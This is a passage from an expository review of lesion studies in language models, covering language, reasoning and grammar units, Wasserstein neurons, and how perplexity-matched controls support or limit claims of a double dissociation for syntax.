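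Other evidence also links the selected units to language. On new material, they responded most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words and to sentences with made-up content words, and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to ordinary language. Small sets of them predicted activity in people's language areas better than random units did, but this advantage disappeared as the sets grew towards 1%. These results show when the units are active, but they don't establish whether the damage from removing them is specific to language.

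### Reasoning and social inference

AlKhamissi and colleagues then looked for units specialised for reasoning and for social inference in ten models further trained to follow instructions. Their reasoning localizer contrasted 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. In people, this kind of contrast engages the network for demanding tasks, which Kean and colleagues found active when people searched for rules.

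The contrast for social inference was between ten stories about someone with a false belief and ten stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds describe something that no longer matches the facts, but only a false belief involves a mind.

The reasoning test was a multiple-choice version of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, with a chance score of 25%. The ten intact models averaged 37.5%. They averaged 34.3% after losing the top 1% of reasoning units and 35.7% after losing random units, a difference of only 1.4 points. Phi-3.5-Mini gave the clearest positive result, falling from 40.3% to 32.1% after the target lesion and rising slightly to 41.6% after random ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, both lesions lowered the score by about nine points.

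If these units support demanding thought, removing them should hurt performance more as problems get harder. AlKhamissi and colleagues report this pattern in three models, including Phi-3.5-Mini. But Phi-3.5-Mini lost 14 points on the easiest problems and fewer than five on the hardest, which isn't the expected pattern. This doesn't refute the idea of specialised reasoning units, because the intact model scored only 32% on the hardest problems and so had fewer points to lose.

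For social inference, the models read short stories from the ToMi benchmark in which someone moves an object while another character is present or absent. The models then chose between two places where that character might think the object is. Lesioning Phi-3.5-Mini's social units lowered its accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 18% and raised its accuracy on true beliefs from 86% to 98%. Random lesions had almost the same effect, giving 18% and 97%. A model would get such scores if it nearly always named the object's current location, whatever the character had seen. A single change, a stronger preference for the current location, could therefore explain both the fall and the rise.

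Results differed in other models. In Mistral 7B, the target lesion did more harm than random lesions, as expected, with accuracy on false beliefs falling from 79% to 64% after the target lesion and to 70% after random lesions. In Qwen2.5-3B, random lesions did far more harm, lowering accuracy from 82% to 47%, while the target lesion lowered it to 77%. A random control can therefore do much less or much more damage than the lesion it is meant to match.

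None of these experiments shows a double dissociation, because the researchers tested each set of units only on its own ability. Testing them on other abilities would have been difficult, because a language model receives every task as text, whereas Kean and colleagues could give people with aphasia a grid of patterns to complete. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the input, and so can't do any task that comes in words. Removing the language units would therefore ruin the mathematics score even if the model could still calculate.

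### Units for 67 grammatical contrasts

Sentences differ from lists of non-words in many ways besides grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a narrower contrast. For each of the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP, they looked for units whose activation was larger for grammatical sentences than for ungrammatical ones. They otherwise followed AlKhamissi and colleagues' method, which treated the entries of each layer's output as units, ranked them by Welch's t and kept the top 1%. They did this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

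The researchers split the 1,000 pairs for each phenomenon into halves and ran the localizer on each half. The two sets of units shared between 63% and 95% of their members, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. To check that the localizer wasn't just picking units with unusually large or variable activations, they reran it with half of the grammatical sentences labelled "ungrammatical", and the overlap dropped to 1.03%. Both halves of a BLiMP set come from the same templates, which could account for some of this stability, but the units also overlapped more than chance would predict with those found on other grammar benchmarks.

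The researchers used half of the pairs to choose which units to lesion and the other half to measure accuracy. The table shows the models' average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Lesion | Chosen units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
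| 1% of units, set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The main result, in the second row, depends heavily on two models. Gemma 3 4B lost 20.9 points and Mistral 7B lost 12.7, while the other five lost 3.9 on average. DeepSeek 7B lost only 0.8. The phenomena with the most stable units did not show the largest losses, so a unit can evidently respond to a grammatical contrast every time without the model depending on it to make the judgement.

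Mean ablation usually replaces each unit's activation with that unit's own average, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues computed one average over all units and layers and wrote it into every ablated unit. In five of the seven models this average was almost zero, so the results were nearly the same as with zero ablation. The extra harm from random lesions in the last row therefore probably arose mostly in the other two models, Gemma and GPT-2 XL. This would fit what Li and Janson call spoofing, since an unsuitable value can disrupt computation in later layers whichever units receive it.

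The researchers mainly wanted to know whether different phenomena use the same units, and found that in general they don't. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and some pairs of phenomena shared almost none. Agreement phenomena shared more. Two phenomena that both concern agreement between determiner and noun ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% for two kinds of subject-verb agreement and 23% for two kinds of anaphor agreement, as in "the girl" and "herself". Units also recurred across these three categories, with overlaps of 15% to 23%, while the overlap between agreement and other parts of grammar was only 6% to 8%.

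As a further control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the agreement units respond to grammar or to changes of wording in general. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, which is less than the overlap among the categories of agreement. The researchers therefore conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

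The agreement units overlap more with the lexical units (13.3%) than with the units for other grammatical phenomena. Agreement pairs, like the lexical pairs, typically differ in the form of one word, whereas some other BLiMP contrasts rearrange the sentence. Part of the overlap among types of agreement could therefore come from a shared response to a changed word.

The overlap isn't limited to English. In Gemma, several types of agreement in Russian and Chinese also stood out for the number of units they shared. Across 57 languages, those with similar syntax tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement. But overlap only shows which units respond, and the researchers say further interventions are needed to establish how much the shared units matter for agreement. They tested each lesion on the phenomenon used to select its units. Testing the lesions on each other's phenomena, for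 example the determiner-noun agreement lesion on question formation and the reverse, would show whether any pair produces a crossover.

### Neurons that predict word classes

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) also found a large contrast between chosen and random units in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*. They looked for MLP neurons that help Llama 3 8B predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the prediction on partial sentences whose next word almost had to belong to one of these classes. They kept the neurons that contributed often, then discarded those that contributed about equally to all four classes.

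This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for an equal number of random neurons. The rate was 59.2% when the model had originally predicted an adjective and 22.3% when it had predicted a noun.

The difference is large, but the random neurons are a weak control. Saki Norouzi and colleagues first selected neurons for their influence on the next word, so removing them should change that word more than removing ordinary neurons would. A badly damaged model that produced arbitrary words would often change the category too. The neurons they discarded for having no preferred class might have been a better control, because those neurons were also influential.

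### Equal numbers and unequal damage

The 5% lesions in the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues show how much the choice of control matters. Removing a random 5% of the units lowered accuracy by 12.72 points, more than the 7.61 points lost by removing the 1% chosen for each phenomenon. A random lesion of some size between 1% and 5% would therefore have lowered accuracy about as much as removing the chosen units did. To learn whether the chosen units are specialised for grammar, one would have to compare the damage these two lesions do to everything else, which BLiMP scores don't measure.

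The location of control units matters as well as their number. The language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found tend to cluster in certain layers, while their random control units could come from any layer. Saki Norouzi and colleagues avoided this difference by drawing as many random neurons from each layer as they had selected in it.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, show that matching controls by number of units can be misleading when the units are whole layers. They studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model with 24 layers. Six use ordinary attention, and 18 use linear attention, which requires computation that grows more slowly with the length of the text. They removed a layer by passing its input on unchanged. For each type of layer, they compared removing all the layers of that type with removing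 the same number of randomly chosen layers, using five random draws.

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| All 18 linear-attention layers | 268,337 |
| 18 random layers (average) | 1,748,920 |
| All 6 attention layers | 625 |
| 6 random layers (average) | 41,154 |

Removing 18 random layers raised perplexity about 6.5 times as much as removing the 18 linear-attention layers. Judged by average accuracy on five benchmarks, however, the two lesions looked about equally severe, at 19.9% and 20.2%. The models scored near chance on several of these tests, so the scores had little room to differ.

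For the smaller lesion the ratio is 66, but this is due to one of the five random draws, which included the network's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so on average they did less damage than removing the attention layers, which gave 625. Borobia and colleagues advise caution about this comparison. Most of these studies use three to five draws, so the average for a size-matched control can depend on whether one draw includes a critical component.

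A very severe target lesion creates a different difficulty. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, made such a lesion in six multilingual models. They trained each model further on English, Chinese and French texts and scored every weight by its size multiplied by the total size of its gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction error depends on that weight. To find a core shared by the three languages, they added each weight's three scores, then set the 1% of weights with the highest totals to zero.

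In Qwen2.5-7B, the lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would give a perplexity of only about 150,000. The lesioned model did much worse than that because it assigned high probability to the wrong tokens.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the core supports the resemblance between language models and the brain. They used each model's internal activity to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Lesioning the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. The core may carry the information the brain also uses, or the lesion may have damaged the model so badly that it no longer carries much information of any kind.

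Cui and colleagues discuss this second explanation. They used a control with randomly chosen weights, and the losses were concentrated in language areas of the brain, but they accept that neither fact fully resolves the problem. They recommend lesions of several sizes, and controls that keep the overall damage to language modelling constant while varying which weights are removed.

Their lesions for single languages are easier to interpret because they can be compared with one another. In Mistral-8B, removing the weights that mattered most for English, Chinese or French harmed predictions of brain activity most for native speakers of that language. General degradation alone would not easily cause each lesion to affect a different group most. The separation was only partial, since the English and French lesions each harmed predictions for both English and French speakers more than for Chinese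 speakers.

An experiment can also use perplexity as its outcome measure. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How syntax specialization emerges in language models*, scored units by how strongly they distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon relative to others. According to Kryvosheieva and colleagues, they found that ablating the most selective units raised perplexity on grammatical sentences. This shows that the model uses those units to predict well-formed text, but not that the impairment is specific to syntax, because perplexity can't separate syntax from other kinds of prediction. Kong and colleagues instead held perplexity equal between their two lesions and compared grammar scores.

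## Wasserstein neurons and the control of equal perplexity

The language units and agreement units described so far were found by contrasting sets of sentences. Kong and colleagues instead measured the distribution of each neuron's pre-activations on ordinary text, picked the 1% of neurons in each layer with the most unusual distributions, and then tested the model's grammar without them. Because the grammar tests played no part in the selection, it can't have favoured neurons that happen to suit those tests.

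The neurons were already known from research on compressing language models. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that most neurons have roughly Gaussian pre-activations, but a few in every layer have very irregular distributions. They called these Wasserstein neurons, after the measure they used to find them.

### Ranking the neurons

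To compute a neuron's Wasserstein distance, the researchers run WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the model and record the neuron's pre-activation at every token. They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so that only the shape of the distribution matters and not its size. They then compare the result with a standard normal distribution:

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

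F⁻¹(z) is the value that a fraction z of the standardised pre-activations fall below, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the normal distribution. In practice, computing the distance means sorting the pre-activations, pairing each with the normal value at the same rank, and averaging the gaps.

Suppose a neuron's standardised value is −1 for half of all tokens and +1 for the other half. Its Wasserstein distance from a bell curve is about 0.54. Sawmya and colleagues report distances of 0.050 for an ordinary neuron in Llama 2 7B and 0.524 for a Wasserstein neuron in the same model. The Wasserstein neuron is therefore about as far from a bell curve as the two-valued neuron.

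Wasserstein distance is a stand-in for a property that the researchers care about more, which is whether a neuron separates similar inputs. They measure this property directly with mapping difficulty. For two tokens with input vectors x₁ and x₂ and pre-activations y₁ and y₂, they compute

ratio = (|y₁ − y₂| / median output gap) ÷ (‖x₁ − x₂‖ / largest input distance)

and then average this ratio over many pairs. For example, let the median output gap be 2 and the largest input distance 10. If two inputs lie 4 apart and their pre-activations differ by 3, the ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.4 = 3.75. If two inputs lie 8 apart and their pre-activations differ by 1, it is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63. A neuron with many ratios of the first kind gives very different responses to similar inputs, and the researchers call such a neuron entangled.

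The two measures mostly pick out the same neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so the top 1% is 143 neurons. Kong and colleagues' overlap scores imply that the two rankings share between 115 and 130 of those 143, depending on the layer. The Wasserstein ranking shares fewer neurons with rankings by how lopsided the distributions are (56 to 99) or how heavy their tails are (22 to 63), so Wasserstein distance isn't just a measure of either of these simpler features.

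### Removing negative pre-activations

The lesion replaces each pre-activation a of a chosen neuron with

a′ = max(a, 0)

The neuron's activation function now returns zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does, and is unchanged for positive ones. This changes the function's output by at most about 0.28, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. In a gated model such as Llama, however, the neuron's other factor multiplies this output, so the effect on its activation can be larger.

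Kong and colleagues removed the negative values because they found the irregular shapes there. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, the distributions of Wasserstein neurons depart from a bell curve mainly among the negative values. In OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU, they do so among the positive values, which makes sense because ReLU erases any difference between two negative values.

One neuron in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, number 5176, shows how a model could use the negative range. The researchers formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens and looked at the ten pairs that the neuron separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. The tokens in these pairs were mostly function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero than the other. GELU gives different outputs for two such values, so later layers can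 still distinguish them, but the lesion makes both outputs exactly zero.

Among other neurons in the same layer, one separated "and" from other tokens, one separated forms of past-tense verbs, and another separated numbers from everything else. Function words, punctuation, verbs and numerals were more common in the 50 most separated pairs for such neurons than in WikiText-2 as a whole.

That comparison is weak because the ratio is high whenever two inputs are very similar. If the inputs for function words tend to resemble one another, any neuron's top pairs would contain many of them. Comparing the top pairs of Wasserstein neurons with those of ordinary neurons would be more informative.

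### The matching procedure

The researchers used two controls. For the size-matched control, they applied the same lesion to a random 1% of the neurons in each layer and repeated this ten times. They constructed the perplexity-matched control as follows:

1. Rank the neurons in each layer by Wasserstein distance.
2. Zero the negative pre-activations of the top 1% in every layer.
3. Measure perplexity on the validation part of WikiText-2.
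4. In an intact copy of the model, zero the negative pre-activations of the bottom m% of every layer, where m is a percentage to be found.
5. Raise m until the perplexity agrees with the result of step 3.

The researchers chose control neurons from the bottom of the ranking to exclude Wasserstein neurons. For the benchmark tests, the share of neurons in the control lesion, m, was 40% in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B. In Llama, the control lesion affected about 183,500 neurons, compared with about 4,600 for the target lesion.

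The paper gives two sizes for the control lesion in Llama, 40% in a figure caption and 35% in the main text. If 35% was enough to match the perplexity, a 40% lesion was slightly too severe. That would exaggerate the control's harm to abilities other than grammar, but also make any sparing of grammar more impressive.

This design improves on the random controls in the previous section in two ways. Both lesions do the same thing to each neuron, and both take a fixed share of every layer, so a difference in results can't arise because one lesion fell mostly on early layers and the other on late ones.

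A drawback is that the matched control is a single set of neurons, because a ranking has only one bottom 40%. The published margins of error are about as large for the intact model as for the lesioned ones, so they must reflect the limited number of test questions. They don't measure how much the scores would vary if one lesioned a different set of neurons that raised perplexity by the same amount.

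### Scores after each lesion

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The grammar scores are as published. The rows for other tasks are averages of the published scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Test | Intact | Target lesion | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Other tasks | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
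| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Other tasks | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Other tasks | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

As in the studies with random controls, lesioning a random 1% of neurons had almost no effect. If this had been the only control, the results for Llama would have been as ambiguous as those for the language units, because the target lesion lowered scores on both grammar and the other tasks.

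In Llama and Mistral, the target lesion and the matched control produced a crossover. In Llama, the control did more harm to the other tasks, lowering their average by about 11 points, compared with 4 for the target lesion, yet TSE was 85.9% after the control and 55.2% after the target lesion. Mistral had the same pattern. Grammar therefore isn't simply the first thing to fail in a damaged model, because the control damaged both models badly and grammar survived. A single resource, in the sense of the argument about patients, can't explain these scores either.

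The control even raised TSE scores, by 1.5 points in Llama and 2.6 in Mistral. The standard errors are 0.1 points, so the limited number of test sentences can't explain the increases. The lesion may have removed information about likely word combinations that sometimes favours the ungrammatical sentence, but nobody has tested this.

The effects vary somewhat around these averages among the eight tasks. The next table gives the drop in percentage points after each lesion, again calculated from the published scores. A negative number means that the score rose. Of the tasks not yet introduced, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, SciQ consists of science questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and WinoGrande tests whether the model can work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

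| Task | Llama, target | Llama, matched | Mistral, target | Mistral, matched | Qwen, target | Qwen, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 4.8 | 15.3 | −0.1 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 20.7 | 1.2 | 13.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.2 | 15.1 | 2.3 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 3.6 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 7.9 | −0.2 | 3.9 |
| PIQA | 2.4 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| SciQ | −0.8 | 9.3 | −1.1 | 10.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
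| TruthfulQA | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | −3.5 | 1.4 | −2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Average | 3.9 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

In both Llama and Mistral, the control did more harm than the target lesion on all eight tasks except TruthfulQA. The crossover in these two models therefore doesn't depend on a favorable choice of task.

In Qwen, by contrast, both lesions lowered scores on the other tasks by about the same amount, 2.0 points for the target and 1.7 for the control, so the averages don't cross. The difference of 0.3 is too small to distinguish from zero. On these averages, Qwen's results could still mean that the target lesion was slightly more severe and that TSE is more sensitive to damage. In a figure caption, Kong and colleagues acknowledge that in Qwen the target lesion did more harm to both kinds of task, though it harmed grammar more.

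Qwen does show a crossover between HellaSwag and TSE. It scored 78.8% on HellaSwag after the target lesion and 74.7% after the control, but 78.6% on TSE after the target lesion and 82.4% after the control. The HellaSwag difference is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling, even though it is the most favourable of eight comparisons. But the two ARC tests went the opposite way from HellaSwag. For Qwen, the evidence therefore supports a dissociation between grammar and HellaSwag, not between grammar and the other abilities as a group.

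### Measuring the interaction

To summarise such results in one number, one can compute an interaction, a measure of how far the difference between two lesions depends on the type of task:

interaction = (target loss − matched loss on grammar) − (target loss − matched loss on other tasks)

Each bracket is an excess loss as defined earlier, so the interaction is the excess loss on grammar minus the excess loss on everything else. If the target lesion did the same amount of extra damage on every task, the interaction would be zero.

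The target lesion lowered Llama's scores by 3.7 points on BLiMP and 29.2 on TSE, an average of 16.45. The control raised both scores, so its average loss was −0.9. The first bracket is therefore 17.35. On the other tasks, the target lesion lowered scores by 3.88 points and the control by 10.55, which makes the second bracket −6.67. The interaction is 17.35 + 6.67, or about 24 points.

The table gives each model's result, calculated from the published scores before rounding. The last two rows repeat the calculation with only one of the grammar benchmarks.

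| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss on BLiMP | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Excess loss on TSE | 30.7 | 32.6 | 3.8 |
| Excess loss on other tasks | −6.7 | −7.2 | 0.3 |
| Interaction | 24.0 | 25.9 | 1.9 |
| Interaction with BLiMP only | 10.7 | 12.1 | 0.4 |
| Interaction with TSE only | 37.4 | 39.8 | 3.5 |

The interaction is positive in all three models, but it is more than ten times as large in Llama and Mistral as in Qwen. Qwen has no crossover, so a positive interaction doesn't require one. The size of the interaction is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats a point on TSE as equal to a point on a test with a different chance level.

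TSE accounts for 84% to 88% of the combined excess loss on the two grammar benchmarks. With BLiMP alone, the interaction in Llama falls to 10.7, and more than half of that comes from the control's harm to the other tasks. After the target lesion, Llama lost 3.7 points on BLiMP, slightly less than its average loss of 3.9 on the other tasks. Without the control, these losses would not suggest that the lesion was selective for grammar.

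The target lesion nearly wipes out performance on TSE but barely affects performance on BLiMP, which needs explaining because both are grammar benchmarks. They cover some of the same phenomena, but BLiMP's score also averages over many sets that test other phenomena, so a severe loss in a few sets would lower it only a little. TSE also concentrates on dependencies that span long or complex stretches of a sentence. The lesion may therefore affect a narrower ability than "syntax" suggests.

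Qwen's small effect may partly reflect a weaker lesion. Qwen's perplexity doubled only when the researchers lesioned 5% of its neurons, while 2% was enough in Llama and Mistral. All the published benchmark scores for Qwen come from the 1% lesion. A fairer comparison would enlarge Qwen's target lesion until it raised perplexity as much as Llama's did, then match a new control to that lesion.

### Which words become harder to predict

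Kong and colleagues also compared how the two lesions affected different parts of speech. They calculated Llama's surprisal at each token in the WikiText-2 validation set, after the target lesion and after the matched control. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token. For each token, they took the difference between the two values and subtracted the average difference over all tokens. They then averaged the results for each part of speech.

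The target lesion made determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles harder to predict than the control lesion did, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Although matching gave the two lesions roughly the same total effect on prediction, they distributed that effect differently across kinds of token. The target lesion may still have made nouns and verbs harder to predict, but no more than the control did when measured against the average.

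Verbs show no excess, even though a model needs the right verb form to pass tests of agreement. This may be because a verb's surprisal depends mostly on which verb it is. After "The author", a model may spread its probability over "laughs", "writes", "thinks" and many other verbs, while still giving nearly all of it to singular forms. A lesion could remove that preference for the singular without adding much to the verb's total surprisal. Auxiliaries such as "is" and "are", by contrast, are few and often differ only in agreement.

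These results fit the claim about grammar and come from ordinary text instead of constructed sentences. They are less specific to grammar than the benchmark scores, though, because predicting a comma or "the" also depends on style and meaning.

### Early and late layers

To find out where in the network the damage arises, the researchers divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four. They lesioned the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons in one group at a time, and then in all groups up to a given depth.

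Lesions in early layers did by far the most harm. On BLiMP, they mainly affected subject-verb agreement and ellipsis, the omission of words that the reader can supply from context. They had a smaller effect on determiner-noun agreement and on binding, the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to. On TSE, lesioning only the first four layers raised the error on words such as "ever" by 20%. Errors then grew steadily as the lesion extended to later layers, including for all three phenomena on TSE.

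Kong and colleagues infer that neurons in early layers set up grammatical information that later layers rely on. This is plausible, but damage to almost any part of an early layer changes the input to every later layer. They reported this analysis only for the target lesion. Lesioning ordinary neurons in the same four layers, with perplexity matched again, would show whether early damage is especially harmful to grammar or to the model's performance in general.

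### Wasserstein neurons during training

The Pythia models have public copies saved throughout training, so researchers can study when a property appears. Kong and colleagues took the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances in the second layer of each finished model and traced them back through these copies. In most models, these neurons became distinct within the first 25,000 training steps, or about 50 billion tokens. Their weights changed direction faster than those of other neurons early in training and more slowly afterwards. The model's accuracy on TSE rose as the neurons' average Wasserstein distance increased.

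This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because many properties of a network change as it learns grammar. The researchers therefore lesioned Pythia 1.4B at successive points in training, zeroing the negative pre-activations of the same 5% of neurons each time. The lesion caused more errors on BLiMP and TSE at points where these neurons' average Wasserstein distance was higher.

The comparison with controls makes this stronger evidence than the timing alone. A lesion can lower grammar scores more later in training simply because a model that hasn't yet learned grammar has none to lose. But that would also apply to the control lesions, and neither the random nor the perplexity-matched control showed more than a slight correlation. The result also extends the finding to a fourth model with a different activation function, though it doesn't extend the double dissociation, since the researchers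 measured only grammar.

### Reversing the sign

In another set of experiments, the researchers altered the activation function of the chosen neurons in other ways and measured perplexity:

- Replacing SiLU with ReLU for positive pre-activations made very little difference.
- Zeroing the positive pre-activations did more harm than zeroing the negative ones.
- Reversing the sign of the negative outputs did the most harm. With 2% of the neurons altered in this way, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277.

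Reversing the sign preserves the magnitude of each output, so the damage can't come from a loss of magnitude. Kong and colleagues conclude that the negative sign itself carries essential information.

The experiment shows that later layers depend on these outputs. It is less clear that it measures the information in them, because reversing the sign both removes information and sends later layers values that point in the wrong direction, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Zeroing the negative pre-activations of 2% of the neurons roughly doubled perplexity in Llama, so the much larger increase after reversal could come mostly from the misleading values. A model with a perplexity of 2,277 would also fail at nearly everything, so this result can't show whether the neurons are specialised for grammar.

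The harm from zeroing positive values suggests that Wasserstein neurons do more than syntax. Sawmya and colleagues found the same by a different method. In Llama 3 8B, they took the 3% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances and set most of those neurons' weights to zero. This impaired the model's mathematics and general reasoning much more than doing the same to random neurons, and performance collapsed when they zeroed at least 95% of the weights.

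The two studies don't contradict each other, because removing most of a neuron's weights affects both its positive and negative range. But Sawmya's team had no perplexity-matched control and didn't test grammar, so nobody has compared the two ranges on the same tasks. Any specialisation for syntax that the double dissociation reveals belongs to the negative range of these neurons, not to the neurons as a whole.

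### A confound in the analysis of pairs

Kong and colleagues wanted to show that the lesion harms grammar because it destroys distinctions between negative values. They took the pairs of tokens that the most entangled neurons in each layer separated most, and sorted the pairs by the signs of their two values. In Pythia 1.4B, pairs with two negative values made up at least 30% of the total in every layer except the first, and were most common in the second. Pairs with two positive values were comparatively rare. In Llama, most pairs had one value of each sign, but pairs with two negative values were again more common in early layers.

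They then lesioned Llama one layer at a time. Lesioning layers with more negative pairs caused more grammatical errors.

Kong's team concedes in an appendix that the lesion itself could produce part of this correlation. If a pair has pre-activations of −1 and −3, zeroing the negative values makes the two identical. A pair with values of −1 and 2 becomes 0 and 2, which a later layer can still distinguish. The lesion therefore does the most damage where negative pairs are common, whether or not those pairs are especially important for grammar. The researchers call the analysis suggestive and say they have yet to lesion each type of pair separately.

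A simpler problem is that any two quantities that decline with depth will correlate across layers. Negative pairs and grammatical damage are both concentrated in the earliest layers, as many other properties of the network would be. The proposed explanation of the double dissociation depends at least partly on this analysis, though the dissociation itself does not.

### Review and replication

In *Input differentiation via negative computation*, Kong, Ning and Shavit presented an earlier form of the argument at a 2025 workshop. Their abstract reported that Wasserstein neurons use negative pre-activations to separate similar inputs, especially syntactic tokens, and that restricting those pre-activations makes a model worse. The abstract didn't claim that the damage was selective for grammar. Kong and colleagues made that claim in the later paper, which passed peer review at ICLR 2026, a leading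 machine-learning conference.

The researchers ran one partial replication. They selected Llama's neurons by mapping difficulty instead of Wasserstein distance, which changed some of the target neurons and reduced the matched control from 40% to 30% of each layer. The target lesion again impaired grammar much more than the matched control did, and the extra surprisal again fell on function words. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the exact ranking, although the two rankings share most of their top neurons and the model was the same.

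No independent group appears to have published a replication. The lesion is simple to apply and the models are public, so the experiment would be fairly easy to repeat. The most useful additions would be a heavier lesion in Qwen and several matched controls for each model, each drawn at random from the neurons outside the top 1%.

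## What equal perplexity rules out and what it leaves open

Matching lesions on perplexity tests the simplest explanation of their effects, that they all do the same kind of damage and differ only in the amount. If that were true, and if perplexity always rose with the amount of damage, two lesions that produced equal perplexity would leave a model with the same score on every task. A reliable difference on one task would then refute the explanation. Without matching, a researcher needs two tasks and a crossover, as in the argument about patients.

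Matching matters more for Qwen than for Llama and Mistral, because Qwen's average scores didn't cross and theirs did. The target lesion lowered Qwen's TSE score by 6.2 points and the control lesion lowered it by 2.4, a difference far larger than sampling error. Kong and colleagues give only rough percentages for the sizes of their control lesions, so a poor match could still explain the difference, but only if the two perplexities differed considerably or TSE is extremely sensitive to small differences in perplexity. One matched control per model is enough for this test, because if all damage were of one kind, it wouldn't matter which neurons were lesioned.

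The lesions therefore damaged more than one thing. It is harder to tell whether one of those things is grammar, and whether the control neurons serve other abilities.

### Two lesions with the same average

Perplexity depends on an average over tokens, which limits how two lesions matched on perplexity can differ. This limit follows from the definition of perplexity, but the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose 40% of the tokens in a text are function words, such as "the" and "of". The table shows how much each of two lesions adds to the loss, the negative log-probability of a token.

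| | Function words (40%) | Other tokens (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Lesion B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both lesions multiply perplexity by exp(0.42), or about 1.5. Lesion B harms every token equally, while lesion A does most of its harm to function words. Because the average harm is the same, lesion A does more harm than lesion B to function words and less to all other tokens. This pattern looks like a double dissociation even though lesion B isn't selective.

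When two lesions produce equal perplexity on the same text, the first half of a double dissociation determines the second. If a fraction p of the tokens belongs to one class, and lesion A raises the average loss on that class by d more than lesion B does, then lesion B must raise the average loss on the remaining tokens by d × p/(1 − p) more than lesion A does. With p = 0.4 and d = 0.48, that difference is 0.48 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.32.

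Kong and colleagues did the part-of-speech analysis on the same text they had used for matching, and they subtracted the average difference. So if determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles average above zero, the remaining tokens must average below zero. The lack of excess for nouns and verbs is therefore partly a result of the arithmetic.

Equal perplexity constrains the benchmark scores less. The benchmarks use other text, and their scores depend on which of several sentences or answers the model ranks highest, so a lesion could raise perplexity as much as its control does and still lower every benchmark score more. Qwen came close to this, scoring lower on grammar after the target lesion than after the control and about the same on average on the other tasks. Equal perplexity therefore did not guarantee the crossover in Llama and Mistral.

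Matching perplexity probably made the control lesion more likely to harm performance on science questions. If the lesion does little harm to the prediction of function words, it has to raise perplexity by harming the prediction of other tokens, and science questions depend heavily on those. Kong and colleagues conclude that the ability to do other tasks is spread across the low-ranked neurons. Their control lesion is weaker evidence for this than the size of its effect suggests, because they enlarged the lesion until it raised perplexity by a fixed amount.

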